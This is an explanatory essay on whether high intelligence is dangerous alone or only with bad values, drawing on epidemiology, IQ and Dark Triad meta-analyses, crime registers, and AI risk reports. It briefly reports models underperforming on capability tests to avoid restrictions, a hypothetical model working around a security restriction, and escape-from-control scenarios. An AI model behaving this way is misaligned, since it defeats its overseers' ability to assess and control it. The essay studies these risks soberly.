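# Is high intelligence dangerous in itself, or only when joined to bad values?

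## What would it mean for intelligence to be dangerous by itself?

People have long asked whether high intelligence is dangerous in itself or only in someone with bad aims, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. Psychologists have studied whether clever people are more callous, and philosophers have asked whether a sufficiently intelligent being would come to want good things. Companies that build AI systems now test new ones for both what they can do and how they tend to behave, and must decide how much weight to give each result.

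In a hypothetical case, two bookkeepers want to steal from their employer. One forges receipts clumsily and loses her job within a month. The other understands the audit well enough to steal for ten years. An honest colleague who is just as clever causes the firm no loss. In this example, intelligence does harm only by making a dishonest person's thefts far more costly.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, judged that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the least prone to act against what its developers or users intend. Yet it put the risk from the model, though very low, above the risk from earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and people used it with less supervision. So a model can be both better behaved and more dangerous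 than earlier ones, which the story of the bookkeepers would not suggest.

### Intelligence, capability, values and power

Intelligence is the general ability to learn, reason and find ways to reach goals. Psychologists estimate it in people with IQ tests. Capability is what a person or AI system can do if it tries, including skills and knowledge. For example, a surgeon of ordinary intelligence is more capable of taking out an appendix than a brilliant person who has never studied medicine. Most evidence about AI concerns capability, because testers measure performance on tasks, and that performance can be very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image.

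Values are what an agent aims at and what it refuses to do. Testers can't observe values directly, but they can measure propensity, which is how often a system behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. Propensity is harder to separate from capability in experiments than in theory. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A tester who relied on those scores would have mistaken a propensity for a lack of ability. The terms are also used inconsistently. Their report lists deception among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control, but defines it as a kind of behaviour, which is something a system does and not merely something it could do.

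Agency is the capacity to make plans and carry them out without step-by-step direction. For AI systems, Bengio and colleagues include using tools, delegating tasks and pursuing goals despite obstacles. They use the word more broadly for people, adding the opportunity and freedom to act on one's choices. Opportunity and freedom fit better under power, the actual ability to change the world, which depends on access, resources and position as well as intelligence.

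Intelligence, agency and power often occur separately. A brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement may have agency and terrible values but has very little power. The heir to a large company may have a great deal of power and quite ordinary intelligence. A chess program can beat any human player, but it has no aims outside the game and no means of pursuing any. The people who deploy an AI system largely determine how much power it has. Bengio and colleagues say it matters which systems an AI can access, which channels it can act through and which permissions it holds. An AI system with access to cloud computing can do things that a customer-service chatbot cannot, even if both run on the same model.

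### Risk factors and multipliers

Calling intelligence dangerous means calling it a risk factor, a term that epidemiologists use in several senses. Huitfeldt (2016), in *Is caviar a risk factor for being a millionaire?*, found four. A risk factor may help identify who has a condition now, help predict who will get it, change the chance of getting it, or be part of the mechanism that causes it. In his invented example, a taste for caviar helps identify millionaires but doesn't predict who will become one, and people who spend most of their income on caviar tend to go bankrupt. Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) similarly distinguished a marker from a causal risk factor. Suppose that rich families send their children to good schools, which raise IQ scores, and also into finance, where large frauds are possible. A high IQ would then be a marker of large fraud, but making someone more intelligent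 would not make them a fraudster.

Some factors that cause harm have an effect of their own, while others only change the effect of another factor. Phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder that leads to intellectual disability, is a pure example of joint causation. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) explains that PKU requires both the relevant genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Because almost everyone eats such a diet and few people carry the genes, genes account for virtually all the variation in who falls ill. The disease therefore looks entirely genetic, even though changing the diet prevents it.

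The same illusion could arise with intelligence. If a group of AI models shared roughly the same flaw in their values, the more capable ones would do more harm, and capability would look like the whole cause. Among people of similar ability, differences in harm would come from differences in character. Both observations could be correct without showing that either capability or bad character is dangerous by itself.

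A factor can also have an effect of its own and increase the effect of another. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* gives the example of blood clots in women who take oral contraceptives, carry a mutation called factor V Leiden, or both. Compared with women who have neither, the odds of a clot are 3.7 times as high with the contraceptive alone and 6.9 times as high with the mutation alone. With both, the observed odds are 34.7 times as high, compared with 9.6 if the two effects simply added up (3.7 + 6.9 − 1, to avoid counting the baseline twice) and 25.7 if they multiplied.

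Whether two factors "interact" therefore depends partly on whether one expects their effects to add or to multiply. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, recount an argument for adding them when a decision's consequences depend on the number of cases, since the relevant measure is then how many extra cases the combination produces. That reasoning also suits harm, because ten extra deaths are equally bad whether the baseline is high or low.

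### The sufficiency, multiplier and correlation claims

The sufficiency claim is that high intelligence is dangerous whatever the agent's values. It requires only that intelligence raises the expected harm even when values are sound, so the term is looser here than in epidemiology, where a sufficient cause inevitably produces its effect. The claim can be tested by comparing agents with sound values who differ in capability but are otherwise in similar positions. If the more capable ones do more harm, that supports the claim. If they do the same amount or less, the claim fails for the range of capability studied, though finding that harm stays level up to the human range would tell us little about systems far beyond it.

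According to the multiplier claim, high intelligence increases the harm that flawed values do but adds none where values are sound, so this claim and the sufficiency claim cannot both be true. The multiplier claim is true only if harm rises with capability among agents with flawed values and does not rise with it among agents with sound ones. A result like the one for blood clots, where each factor does some damage alone and the two together do much more, would therefore refute it, although people might loosely call that result a multiplier.

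The correlation claim is that more intelligent agents tend to have better, or worse, values than less intelligent ones. It is about values, not harm. A consistent association in representative samples would support it, and an association close to zero would count against it. The claim differs from the orthogonality thesis in philosophy, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible rather than which are common. Studies of the correlation are prone to two kinds of error, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) describes in general terms. One is confounding, where something else influences both variables. For example, a developer may put more safety work into its newer models, which are also its more capable ones. Capability and values would then improve together even if capability had no effect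 on values. The other is selection. A study of convicted fraudsters misses those clever enough to avoid conviction, so it may find a link between intelligence and character that does not hold in the general population.

The correlation claim is compatible with either of the others. Intelligence might make most people kinder and still make the unkind ones more destructive. It would then affect harm both directly and through values. Igelström and colleagues note that when a cause interacts with the variable it works through, its direct effect differs across levels of that variable, and subtracting that effect from the total no longer leaves a meaningful remainder. If the multiplier claim is true, then, there may be no single answer to how much danger comes from intelligence and how much from values.

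### How harm comes about

It helps to break expected harm into parts:

Expected harm = opportunities × chance of attempting × chance of succeeding × size of the harm

Each chance depends on the step before it, so the chance of success means the chance that the agent succeeds if it tries. Anthropic uses a simple form of this in its risk assessment. A model can do harm along one of the routes the company examines only if it attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. The company judges the likelihood of an attempt from evidence about the model's alignment, and the likelihood of success from evidence about monitoring and security. Bengio and colleagues make a similar division for scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. They write that capability alone is not enough, since these scenarios also require a harmful propensity and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity.

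Intelligence could affect every term. It could raise the number of opportunities, because people give important work to those who do it well; Anthropic expects that models as able as its own research scientists would routinely handle large technical jobs with very little oversight. It could raise or lower the chance of attempting, since a clever agent notices more ways to cheat but also foresees more of the consequences. It most obviously affects the chance of succeeding, though defenders can use intelligence too, and Anthropic has its model look for weaknesses in the closed environments meant to contain it. On the size of the harm, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) asserts that more capable systems bring larger-scale risks. The paper shows this with rising curves but describes them as illustrative, so they are not evidence for the claim.

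An example with invented numbers shows how to tell the claims apart. Suppose four groups of agents combine low or high capability with flawed or sound values, and each group has 1,000 opportunities to do damage. Agents with flawed values attempt it 2% of the time, or 20 times per group, and agents with sound values never do. At low capability, one attempt in 20 succeeds and does 1 unit of harm. At high capability, half succeed and each does 10 units. Agents with flawed values therefore do 1 unit of harm at low capability and 100 at high capability, while agents with sound values do none at either level.

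Suppose instead that the damage comes from projects whose danger nobody has noticed. Well-meaning and malicious agents take these up equally often, 20 times in 1,000. The success rates and sizes do not change.

| Expected harm (units) | Only the combination is dangerous: low capability | Only the combination is dangerous: high capability | Capability alone is dangerous: low capability | Capability alone is dangerous: high capability |
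|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Flawed values | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The multiplier claim and the sufficiency claim differ only in the row for sound values, so deciding between them requires evidence about able agents with sound values. Evidence about able wrongdoers is equally consistent with both claims.

Leaving values out of the comparison is just as misleading. If one agent in 100 has flawed values and only the combination of flawed values and high capability is dangerous, the average harm per 1,000 opportunities is 0.01 units at low capability and 1 unit at high capability. An investigator who never measured values would find a hundredfold difference in harm and might well conclude that capability was dangerous by itself.

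### Harm without a bad aim

The projects with unnoticed dangers point to a problem with the multiplier claim, because people and machines also do harm by mistake or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Anthropic's assessment leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, but it includes the side effects of misaligned actions, whether or not the model intended the damage. For example, it describes a scenario, which it rates as unlikely, in which a model works around a security restriction to finish a task and leaves a permanent weakness behind. That model would only be trying to complete its assignment, so it is unclear whether its values are flawed.

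The answer depends on how "sound values" is defined, and the definition can settle the dispute before anyone looks at the evidence. If sound values are those that never lead to harm, the multiplier claim is true by definition, because every accident counts as evidence of flawed values. If they require only the absence of malice, the claim is easy to refute, because an engineer who is kind but reckless is a counterexample. A workable standard between these is that an agent has sound values if it does not aim at harm, takes reasonable care to avoid causing it, and respects legitimate limits on what it may do. Observers have to judge this by what the agent knew and chose at the time, not by the outcome. The model that works around the security restriction has flawed values by this standard, but a careful surgeon whose patient dies of an unforeseeable reaction does not.

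Harm that remains after this test counts towards the sufficiency claim if it grows with capability, and it might. For accidents, "attempting" has to mean taking an action that could go wrong, and "succeeding" has to mean that it does. Suppose a careful system makes a serious error in one action out of 100, and people trust it with 100 actions. A more intelligent successor errs once in 1,000 actions, so people trust it with 10,000. The expected number of serious errors rises from 1 to 10, although the successor is ten times as reliable and its values are no worse. If people had kept to 100 actions, the expected number would have fallen to 0.1. The rise comes from greater intelligence together with the power that people granted because of it.

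It also matters whose values we examine. Grey and Segerie separate misalignment from misuse, in which a person turns an AI system to harmful ends and the system may work as its designers intended. In the simplest case of misuse, the bad values are the user's and much of the capability is the machine's. What they call systemic risks, such as mass unemployment from automation, can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. A defender of the multiplier claim could reply that whoever deployed the systems should have taken more care. That reply is fair if the damage was foreseeable, but unforeseeable damage is hard to blame on anyone's values. Such damage is evidence for the sufficiency claim to the extent that more capable systems bring more of it.

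## Are highly intelligent people more or less malevolent than others?

The correlation claim is easiest to test in people, because psychologists have measured both intelligence and character for decades. Much of their research concerns malevolent traits, or lasting tendencies to exploit or hurt others. Three of these, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, make up the Dark Triad. Machiavellian people are calculating and manipulative and have no firm moral standards. Narcissists feel superior to others and try to dominate them. Psychopaths lack empathy and remorse, and are often charming, deceitful and impulsive. Some researchers add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering.

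*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) sets out two opposing predictions. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, highly intelligent people are more likely than others to have exploitative personalities, perhaps because clever people can treat others badly with fewer consequences for themselves. According to the "compensatory" hypothesis, people who lack the ability to succeed by accepted means turn to manipulation instead, so malevolent people should be less intelligent than average. The "evil genius" idea has a long history. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed good intelligence among the marks of a psychopath in 1941, and the psychopathic mastermind has since become a stock character in fiction.

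### Measuring malevolence and intelligence

Researchers who study the general population usually use questionnaires in which people rate how well statements describe them. The standard instrument in prisons and secure hospitals is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their file and gives a score from 0 to 40. Researchers often classify people who score 30 or more as psychopaths.

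The checklist has two main parts. Factor 1 covers the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, such as superficial charm, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers an impulsive, thrill-seeking lifestyle and a history of antisocial behaviour. Factor 1 is closer to what most people mean by bad values, since a person can be reckless without wanting to exploit anyone.

Intelligence tests range from the Wechsler scales, which combine verbal and non-verbal tasks, to short tests such as the Wonderlic, which employers use in hiring. Researchers calculate the correlation between intelligence scores and scores for a trait such as psychopathy. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one trait that goes along with variation in the other. For a correlation of −0.07, that share is about half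 of 1%. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so at that correlation a person whose psychopathy is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about one IQ point below average.

### Intelligence and the Dark Triad

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples, nearly all from the United States and Canada, and found no significant relation between intelligence and any of the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The result contradicts both the hypothesis that people with these traits tend to be more intelligent and the hypothesis that they tend to be less intelligent. However, they excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, because psychologists had devised the Dark Triad to describe the general population.

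That omission could have distorted the result, as Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) argue in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*. The best-known measure of psychopathy was, after all, designed for prisoners. Their meta-analysis, a preprint covering 94 studies, therefore included prisoners, patients and children as well as the general population. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) covered 143 studies and also included offenders.

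| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Dark Triad trait | between −0.05 and 0.03 | 10,313 in total | O'Boyle and colleagues |
| Psychopathy | −0.07 | 27,094 | Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues |
| Psychopathy | −0.075 | 34,253 | Michels |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | 1,901 | Michels |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 2,634 | Michels |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 | 2,151 | Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues |

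The three analyses agree closely, but they are not independent, because Michels took dozens of studies from the other two. The figures for Machiavellianism and narcissism also come from far fewer people than those for psychopathy. They are compatible with a true correlation from slightly below zero to about 0.07.

The small negative link between intelligence and psychopathy comes from Factor 2, the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.09 between intelligence and Factor 2, but only 0.005 between intelligence and Factor 1, which includes callousness. Michels found the same pattern and suggested that it arises because many Factor 2 items concern crime and rule-breaking, and people who commit crimes tend to score lower on intelligence tests. Intelligent people therefore seem slightly less reckless than others, but no less callous.

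The results behind these averages vary more between studies than chance would produce. In the analysis by Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues, psychopathy was associated with lower intelligence among women (a correlation of −0.19) but was unrelated to it among men. On Factor 1 alone, the correlation was −0.17 for women and 0.05 for men. O'Boyle and colleagues found that more intelligent students were slightly more Machiavellian (0.08), whereas outside universities the relation was slightly negative (−0.04). They also suspected that the link might be quite strong in occupations where success depends on handling people. Nobody predicted most of these differences, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some by luck, so these differences are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings.

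### Could restricted samples hide a stronger link?

A study of university students covers only part of the range of human intelligence, and a study of violent prisoners covers only part of the range of psychopathy. Such range restriction shrinks correlations towards zero. If u is the spread (standard deviation) of a trait in the sample divided by its spread in the full population, a true correlation r appears in the sample as

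r(sample) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

A sample with half the normal spread in IQ would turn a true correlation of −0.20 into about −0.10.

Seven research groups gave Michels raw data on 966 people, who had high psychopathy scores and an average IQ of 93. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was around −0.1 within most of the data sets, but −0.32 in the combined data. Michels suggested that range restriction had weakened the correlation in the separate samples, though he trusted the main meta-analysis, with over 100 studies, more than this small subset.

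The formula gives reason to doubt that range restriction is the whole explanation. A true correlation of −0.32 would appear as −0.1 only if the sample had about 30% of the combined spread in one of the traits. For IQ, that means a standard deviation of around 4 points, and few groups are so uniform. Differences between the groups' averages could also make the combined correlation stronger. If patients in one secure hospital have high psychopathy scores and low IQs, and offenders in a community programme have lower psychopathy scores and higher IQs, combining them produces a strong negative correlation even if the two traits are almost unrelated within each group. The correlation would then reflect how courts and hospitals sort people. Michels also had to convert scores from different tests to common scales, and errors in the conversion could separate the groups further.

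So range restriction may hide a modest relationship, but is unlikely to hide a strong one. It also can't explain why Factor 2 shows a link and Factor 1 doesn't, unless the samples were much more restricted on one factor than on the other.

### Honesty and kindness

People can lack malevolence without having good character, so studies of ordinary personality provide a useful second test. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples totalling 162,636 people. Two of the traits it examined, agreeableness and honesty–humility, are close to values. Agreeableness includes trust, altruism and sympathy. Honesty–humility includes sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and some psychologists regard it as the opposite of what the Dark Triad traits have in common.

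Neither agreeableness nor honesty–humility had a meaningful relationship with intelligence. The correlation was 0.00 for agreeableness, among 109,984 people, and 0.02 for honesty–humility, among 32,165. The narrower traits within them were not consistently related to intelligence. More intelligent people described themselves as slightly less greedy but also slightly less modest. They rated themselves slightly less altruistic on one questionnaire and slightly more compassionate on another. All of these correlations were 0.10 or smaller.

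About two-thirds of the people behind the honesty–humility result were job applicants, who want to appear honest. All 20,939 of them came from one of the samples that Anglim and colleagues added. Their share of the influence on the average is smaller than two-thirds, because the statistical method stops a single large sample from dominating. Anglim and colleagues note that intelligent people may be better at working out which answers an employer would like. If so, the true correlation between intelligence and honesty would be a little lower than the measured one.

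Faking seems to distort the result only slightly, at least for agreeableness. Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of real and simulated job selection in which the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness was 0.06, compared with roughly zero in ordinary research. Self-reports may be less reliable for malevolent people. O'Boyle and colleagues point out that narcissists have a distorted view of themselves and that people can easily give false answers to questions about manipulation and callousness. They recommend asking acquaintances instead, which would help unless the person has deceived them too.

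Some studies find much stronger relationships. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta studied 701 people for the website Clearer Thinking. In *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (2024), they report that people with higher IQs were less narcissistic (a correlation of −0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but no less Machiavellian (−0.02). In a sample of that size, a correlation of −0.20 is about five standard errors from zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. They say they don't know why their results differ from the meta-analyses.

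There may be no conflict over sadism, since neither O'Boyle and colleagues nor Michels examined it. Low intelligence and cruelty may really be linked, but careless answering is a simpler possible explanation. People who click through a survey without reading it do badly on the IQ questions and give middling answers to statements about enjoying cruelty, which attentive people nearly always reject. A modest number of such people could make low scorers look more sadistic than they are. Until other researchers repeat the result with checks for attention, it is weak evidence that intelligence makes people kinder.

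### Intelligence and crime

The link between intelligence and malevolence is clearer in what people do than in how they describe themselves. Many studies have found that people with lower intelligence are more likely to commit crimes. Nordic countries are especially good places to study this because they long tested almost all young men for military service and keep national records of convictions.

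Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, used Finnish data to examine the shape of the relationship between intelligence and crime. Their sample had more than 20,000 men, according to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, and included nearly all Finnish men born in 1987. According to the psychologist Thompson (2015), men with lower intelligence offended more, across several measures of both intelligence and offending. The relationship was mostly linear, with some curvature at the highest and lowest levels of intelligence.

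Testing the "evil genius" hypothesis requires knowing how offending changes with IQ at the top of the range. If offending falls steadily as IQ rises, the most intelligent men should be the most law-abiding. If it levels off or rises again at the top, a slope calculated from everyone else is a poor guide to how often these men offend. A mostly straight line rules out a large reversal across the upper half of the range, but not one confined to a few men at the very top.

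Intelligent people are about as callous and as agreeable as anyone else but commit fewer recorded crimes. This may be because intelligence reduces crime in ways that have little to do with values. A man with a well-paid job gains less from burglary and loses more if he goes to prison. Someone who thinks ahead may decide against a robbery purely because the police would probably catch him. Both are less likely to attempt the crime, without caring any more about the victim. Intelligence's stronger link with Factor 2 than with Factor 1 fits this explanation.

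### Confounding by family, income and schooling

Confounding may also account for part of the link between low intelligence and crime. For example, children who grow up poor often attend worse schools and live in places with more crime. The link has remained after researchers adjusted for childhood social position, ethnicity and parents' characteristics, so many assume that low intelligence causes crime. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched test scores at 18 to violent convictions for 700,514 men born in Sweden. It warns against accepting the causal explanation too quickly, because social and economic differences are very hard to measure and adjusting for a few of them may leave much of their influence in place.

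Genes are another possible source of confounding. *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of more than a million Swedish men. It found that the sons of men with criminal records tended to have lower cognitive ability. The researchers concluded that this was due to genes shared by father and son, not to a direct effect of the fathers' behaviour. Such genes could also contribute to the link between a man's own test scores and his crimes.

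Behaviour could also affect intelligence. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathic traits may miss school through truancy, suspension or imprisonment, and so lose the modest increase in IQ that schooling brings. These explanations all weaken the case that raising someone's intelligence would make them less likely to offend. They matter less for the claim that there is a correlation, which can be true whatever the cause.

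### Crimes that nobody records

Registers contain only convictions, so they are prone to the same selection error as a study of convicted fraudsters. Suppose two groups of 10,000 men, one of average intelligence and one highly intelligent, each include 400 offenders. If courts convict half of the offenders in the first group but only a quarter in the second, the register will list 200 men from the first group and 100 from the second. An investigator would conclude that high intelligence halves the risk of offending, although in this example it has no effect on offending.

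Surveys that ask people about their own offences can reveal crimes the police never recorded, which is why J. C. Oleson relied on them in *Criminal Genius* (2016), his study of offenders with very high IQs. But the results depend on who agrees to take part and how candid they are. A skilled deceiver can lie in a questionnaire and leave no evidence for a court, so surveys and criminal records can both miss their crimes. Both errors make intelligent people look better than they are, so combining the two kinds of data does not cancel them out.

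It is uncertain how much intelligence helps offenders avoid detection, and the effect probably varies by type of crime. Planning helps a person conceal embezzlement for years, but it is much less useful to someone who starts a fight outside a bar. Differences in detection should therefore distort the Swedish registers' figures for violent convictions less than they would distort figures for fraud.

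A register that counts convictions also does not measure how much damage each crime did. A shoplifter and a financier who ruins thousands of savers may each appear as one offender. This makes the data a limited test of the multiplier claim, because intelligent people could commit fewer crimes but cause more damage with each one, and a count of offenders would show only the first effect.

Comparing offending among psychopaths of different intelligence is a more direct test of whether intelligence makes bad character more harmful. The few studies that have done this have conflicting results. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cite one by Muñoz and colleagues, in which psychopaths with higher intelligence committed more violent offences, and another by Salekin and colleagues, in which IQ made no difference to offending. They also cite a third study, in which high intelligence was protective, but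 it was not specifically about psychopaths. This is too little evidence to settle the question, and any study of psychopaths in custody is open to the same selection error as the registers.

### What a near-zero correlation implies about the most intelligent

Very few people in any of these studies are exceptionally intelligent. If IQ scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. A representative sample as large as O'Boyle and colleagues' would contain about 14 such people, the Finnish cohort about 27, and the Clearer Thinking sample probably one. Even the Swedish registers would contain only about 950. If 1% of those men had a violent conviction, any conclusion about violent men of exceptional intelligence would rest on nine or ten people.

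A correlation calculated from everyone else can still be used to estimate psychopathy among exceptionally intelligent people if psychopathy scores, like IQ, follow a normal curve and the straight-line relationship continues to the highest IQs. In that case, about 2.3% of the general population are more than two standard deviations above average in psychopathy. Among people with an IQ of 145, the share would be 1.3% if the correlation is −0.07, the average that Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found, and 3.2% if it is 0.05, their figure for men on Factor 1. Correlations that make almost no difference among ordinary people can therefore change the share among people with very high IQs by a factor of more than two. Even so, under these assumptions the great majority of exceptionally intelligent people would not be psychopaths, so neither figure comes close to supporting the "evil genius" of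 fiction.

A near-zero average correlation is almost no evidence about whether the relationship changes among the most intelligent people. Suppose that intelligence and psychopathy were unrelated in 99.9% of the population, but that people in the top 0.1% for intelligence were on average a full standard deviation more psychopathic than everyone else. The correlation for the whole population would be only about 0.003. Michels's estimate for psychopathy, based on more than 34,000 people, has a margin of error of about ±0.025, so it is too imprecise to distinguish this case from no relationship at all. The same would be true if the top 0.1% were a full standard deviation less psychopathic.

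Researchers can look for such changes by testing whether a curve fits the data better than a straight line. Michels did this with his raw data and found that a curve explained almost nothing extra, but his sample had an average IQ of 93, and probably only about three people scored above 130. Anglim and colleagues, who had data on many more people, also found minimal evidence of a curved relationship between personality and intelligence, which makes a gradual change across the upper range unlikely. However, a simple curve fitted to everyone is poorly suited to detecting a change that affects only one person in a thousand. A better test would be to recruit several hundred people with exceptionally high scores and ask those who live and work with them about their character.

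## How rare are people who are both able and malevolent, and does AI change that?

Intelligence and malevolence are almost unrelated in the general population, so a small number of people must be extreme in both. These people are disproportionately dangerous because killing a great many people takes both a motive and the ability to do it. A violent man with no training can attack a school but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or start an epidemic, while a skilled virologist who might be able to start an epidemic almost certainly doesn't want to.

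About 25 years ago, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that this protection would weaken. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. Dario Amodei applies the warning to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He heads Anthropic, so he is describing a danger that his own company's products could create.

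### Amodei's argument

Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, an intense grievance or instability to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit.

Amodei accepts that there are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician with an anti-technological ideology who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind a series of anthrax attacks in 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Amodei argues that such cases become famous because they are so unusual. He adds that none of these attackers used a contagious agent, because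 they could not make or obtain one. Aum Shinrikyo had tried to produce biological weapons with the help of a member trained in virology, but failed.

AI could remove this protection by giving ability to people who already have the motive. Amodei writes that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He worries mainly about a system that guides an ordinary person through a difficult process over weeks or months, helping whenever something goes wrong as technical support would, rather than a chatbot that recites facts. People with expertise could also use AI to do more damage than they can now.

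Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that able people rarely want to kill. Amodei replies that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will be able, whatever the correlation between ability and wanting to kill. Suppose that one in 10,000 untrained people and one in 100,000 trained people want to carry out a large attack, and that only trained people can succeed. Every successful attacker would then be trained, even though trained people are a tenth as likely to want to attack.

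A few famous cases can't establish a negative correlation, and Amodei says only that there may be one. Psychologists have measured how IQ correlates with personality, whereas his correlation would be between a whole way of life, including years of training and a good career, and the wish to commit mass murder. Fear of losing that career is part of what restrains his imagined virologist, and a person who gets the same ability from an AI system has no such career to lose.

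### How many people are extreme in both?

If IQ follows a normal curve, 0.135% of people score above 145, which is about 10.8 million people in a world of 8 billion. If malevolence is unrelated to intelligence, roughly 108,000 of them are also among the most malevolent 1% of humanity.

If the two traits are correlated, the number is

8 billion × ∫₃^∞ φ(x) × [1 − Φ((2.326 − ρx) / √(1 − ρ²))] dx

x is IQ in standard deviations above the average, so the integral starts at 3, which is an IQ of 145. The correlation is ρ, and the most malevolent 1% are those more than 2.326 standard deviations above the average in malevolence. φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a person with IQ x is in the most malevolent 1%.

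| Correlation between intelligence and malevolence | Share of people above IQ 145 who are in the most malevolent 1% | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 164,000 |
| 0 | 1% | 108,000 |
| −0.07 | 0.52% | 56,000 |
| −0.1 | 0.38% | 41,000 |
| −0.2 | 0.12% | 13,000 |

A correlation of −0.1 between intelligence and malevolence would be very hard to notice in everyday life. Among people of above-average intelligence, it lowers the share in the most malevolent 1% only from 1% to about 0.8%, but above an IQ of 145 it cuts the share by more than half. People above 145 are on average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, so the correlation lowers their average malevolence by about a third of a standard deviation. The normal curve falls so steeply near the cut-off for the top 1% that this small shift leaves far fewer people beyond it.

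The largest meta-analyses put the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy at about −0.07, which would give 56,000 people. That figure is only a rough estimate, because the calculation assumes that the traits follow a joint normal distribution even at the extremes, where researchers have hardly any data, and the 8 billion includes children. The IQ cutoff of 145 affects the result even more than the correlation does. With a cutoff of 130 and no correlation, about 1.8 million people would be in both groups. A high IQ is also not the same as the ability to carry out an attack, since most people with an IQ of 145 have never worked in a laboratory.

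Being in the most malevolent 1% is also very different from wanting to kill large numbers of people. *What is malevolence?* describes a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, in which nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. The same share of humanity would be more than a billion people, and almost none of them ever attempt mass murder. Amodei can name only two individuals and a cult across several decades. If tens of thousands of people are both exceptionally intelligent and highly malevolent, the great majority of them must never attempt it either, though some attempts may have failed without becoming known.

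### If everyone had the ability

If AI gave everyone the ability that only the most intelligent people have now, all of the most malevolent 1% would be able, which is 80 million of the world's 8 billion people. That is about 740 times the present number if ability and malevolence are uncorrelated, and about 1,900 times if their correlation is −0.1.

Amodei stresses that AI would break the correlation between ability and motive, but in this calculation the correlation provides only a small part of the protection. A correlation of −0.1 reduces the number of dangerous people by a factor of 2.6, while the rarity of high ability reduces it by a factor of 740. His conclusion would therefore hold almost as well if intelligence and malevolence were unrelated.

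Eighty million is an upper bound. The real number would be far lower, because an attacker needs materials and somewhere to work as well as instructions. These barriers could be stronger. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing genetic material from a dangerous virus. He supports compulsory screening of such orders, but only in addition to safeguards on AI systems.

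Those safeguards are another barrier. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with weapons and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to detect and block dangerous answers. Amodei says the classifiers resist even sophisticated attacks, but that some companies have none and no rule requires the others to keep theirs.

An attacker would also need practical skill and persistence. These are harder to assess, because an AI system might provide some of each.

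### Does AI make up for missing skill?

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. They measure it by giving similar tasks to people with and without AI and comparing the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no classifiers to block dangerous requests. Participants received safety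 training and four hours of practice with AI, but nobody taught them the biology or told them which materials to choose.

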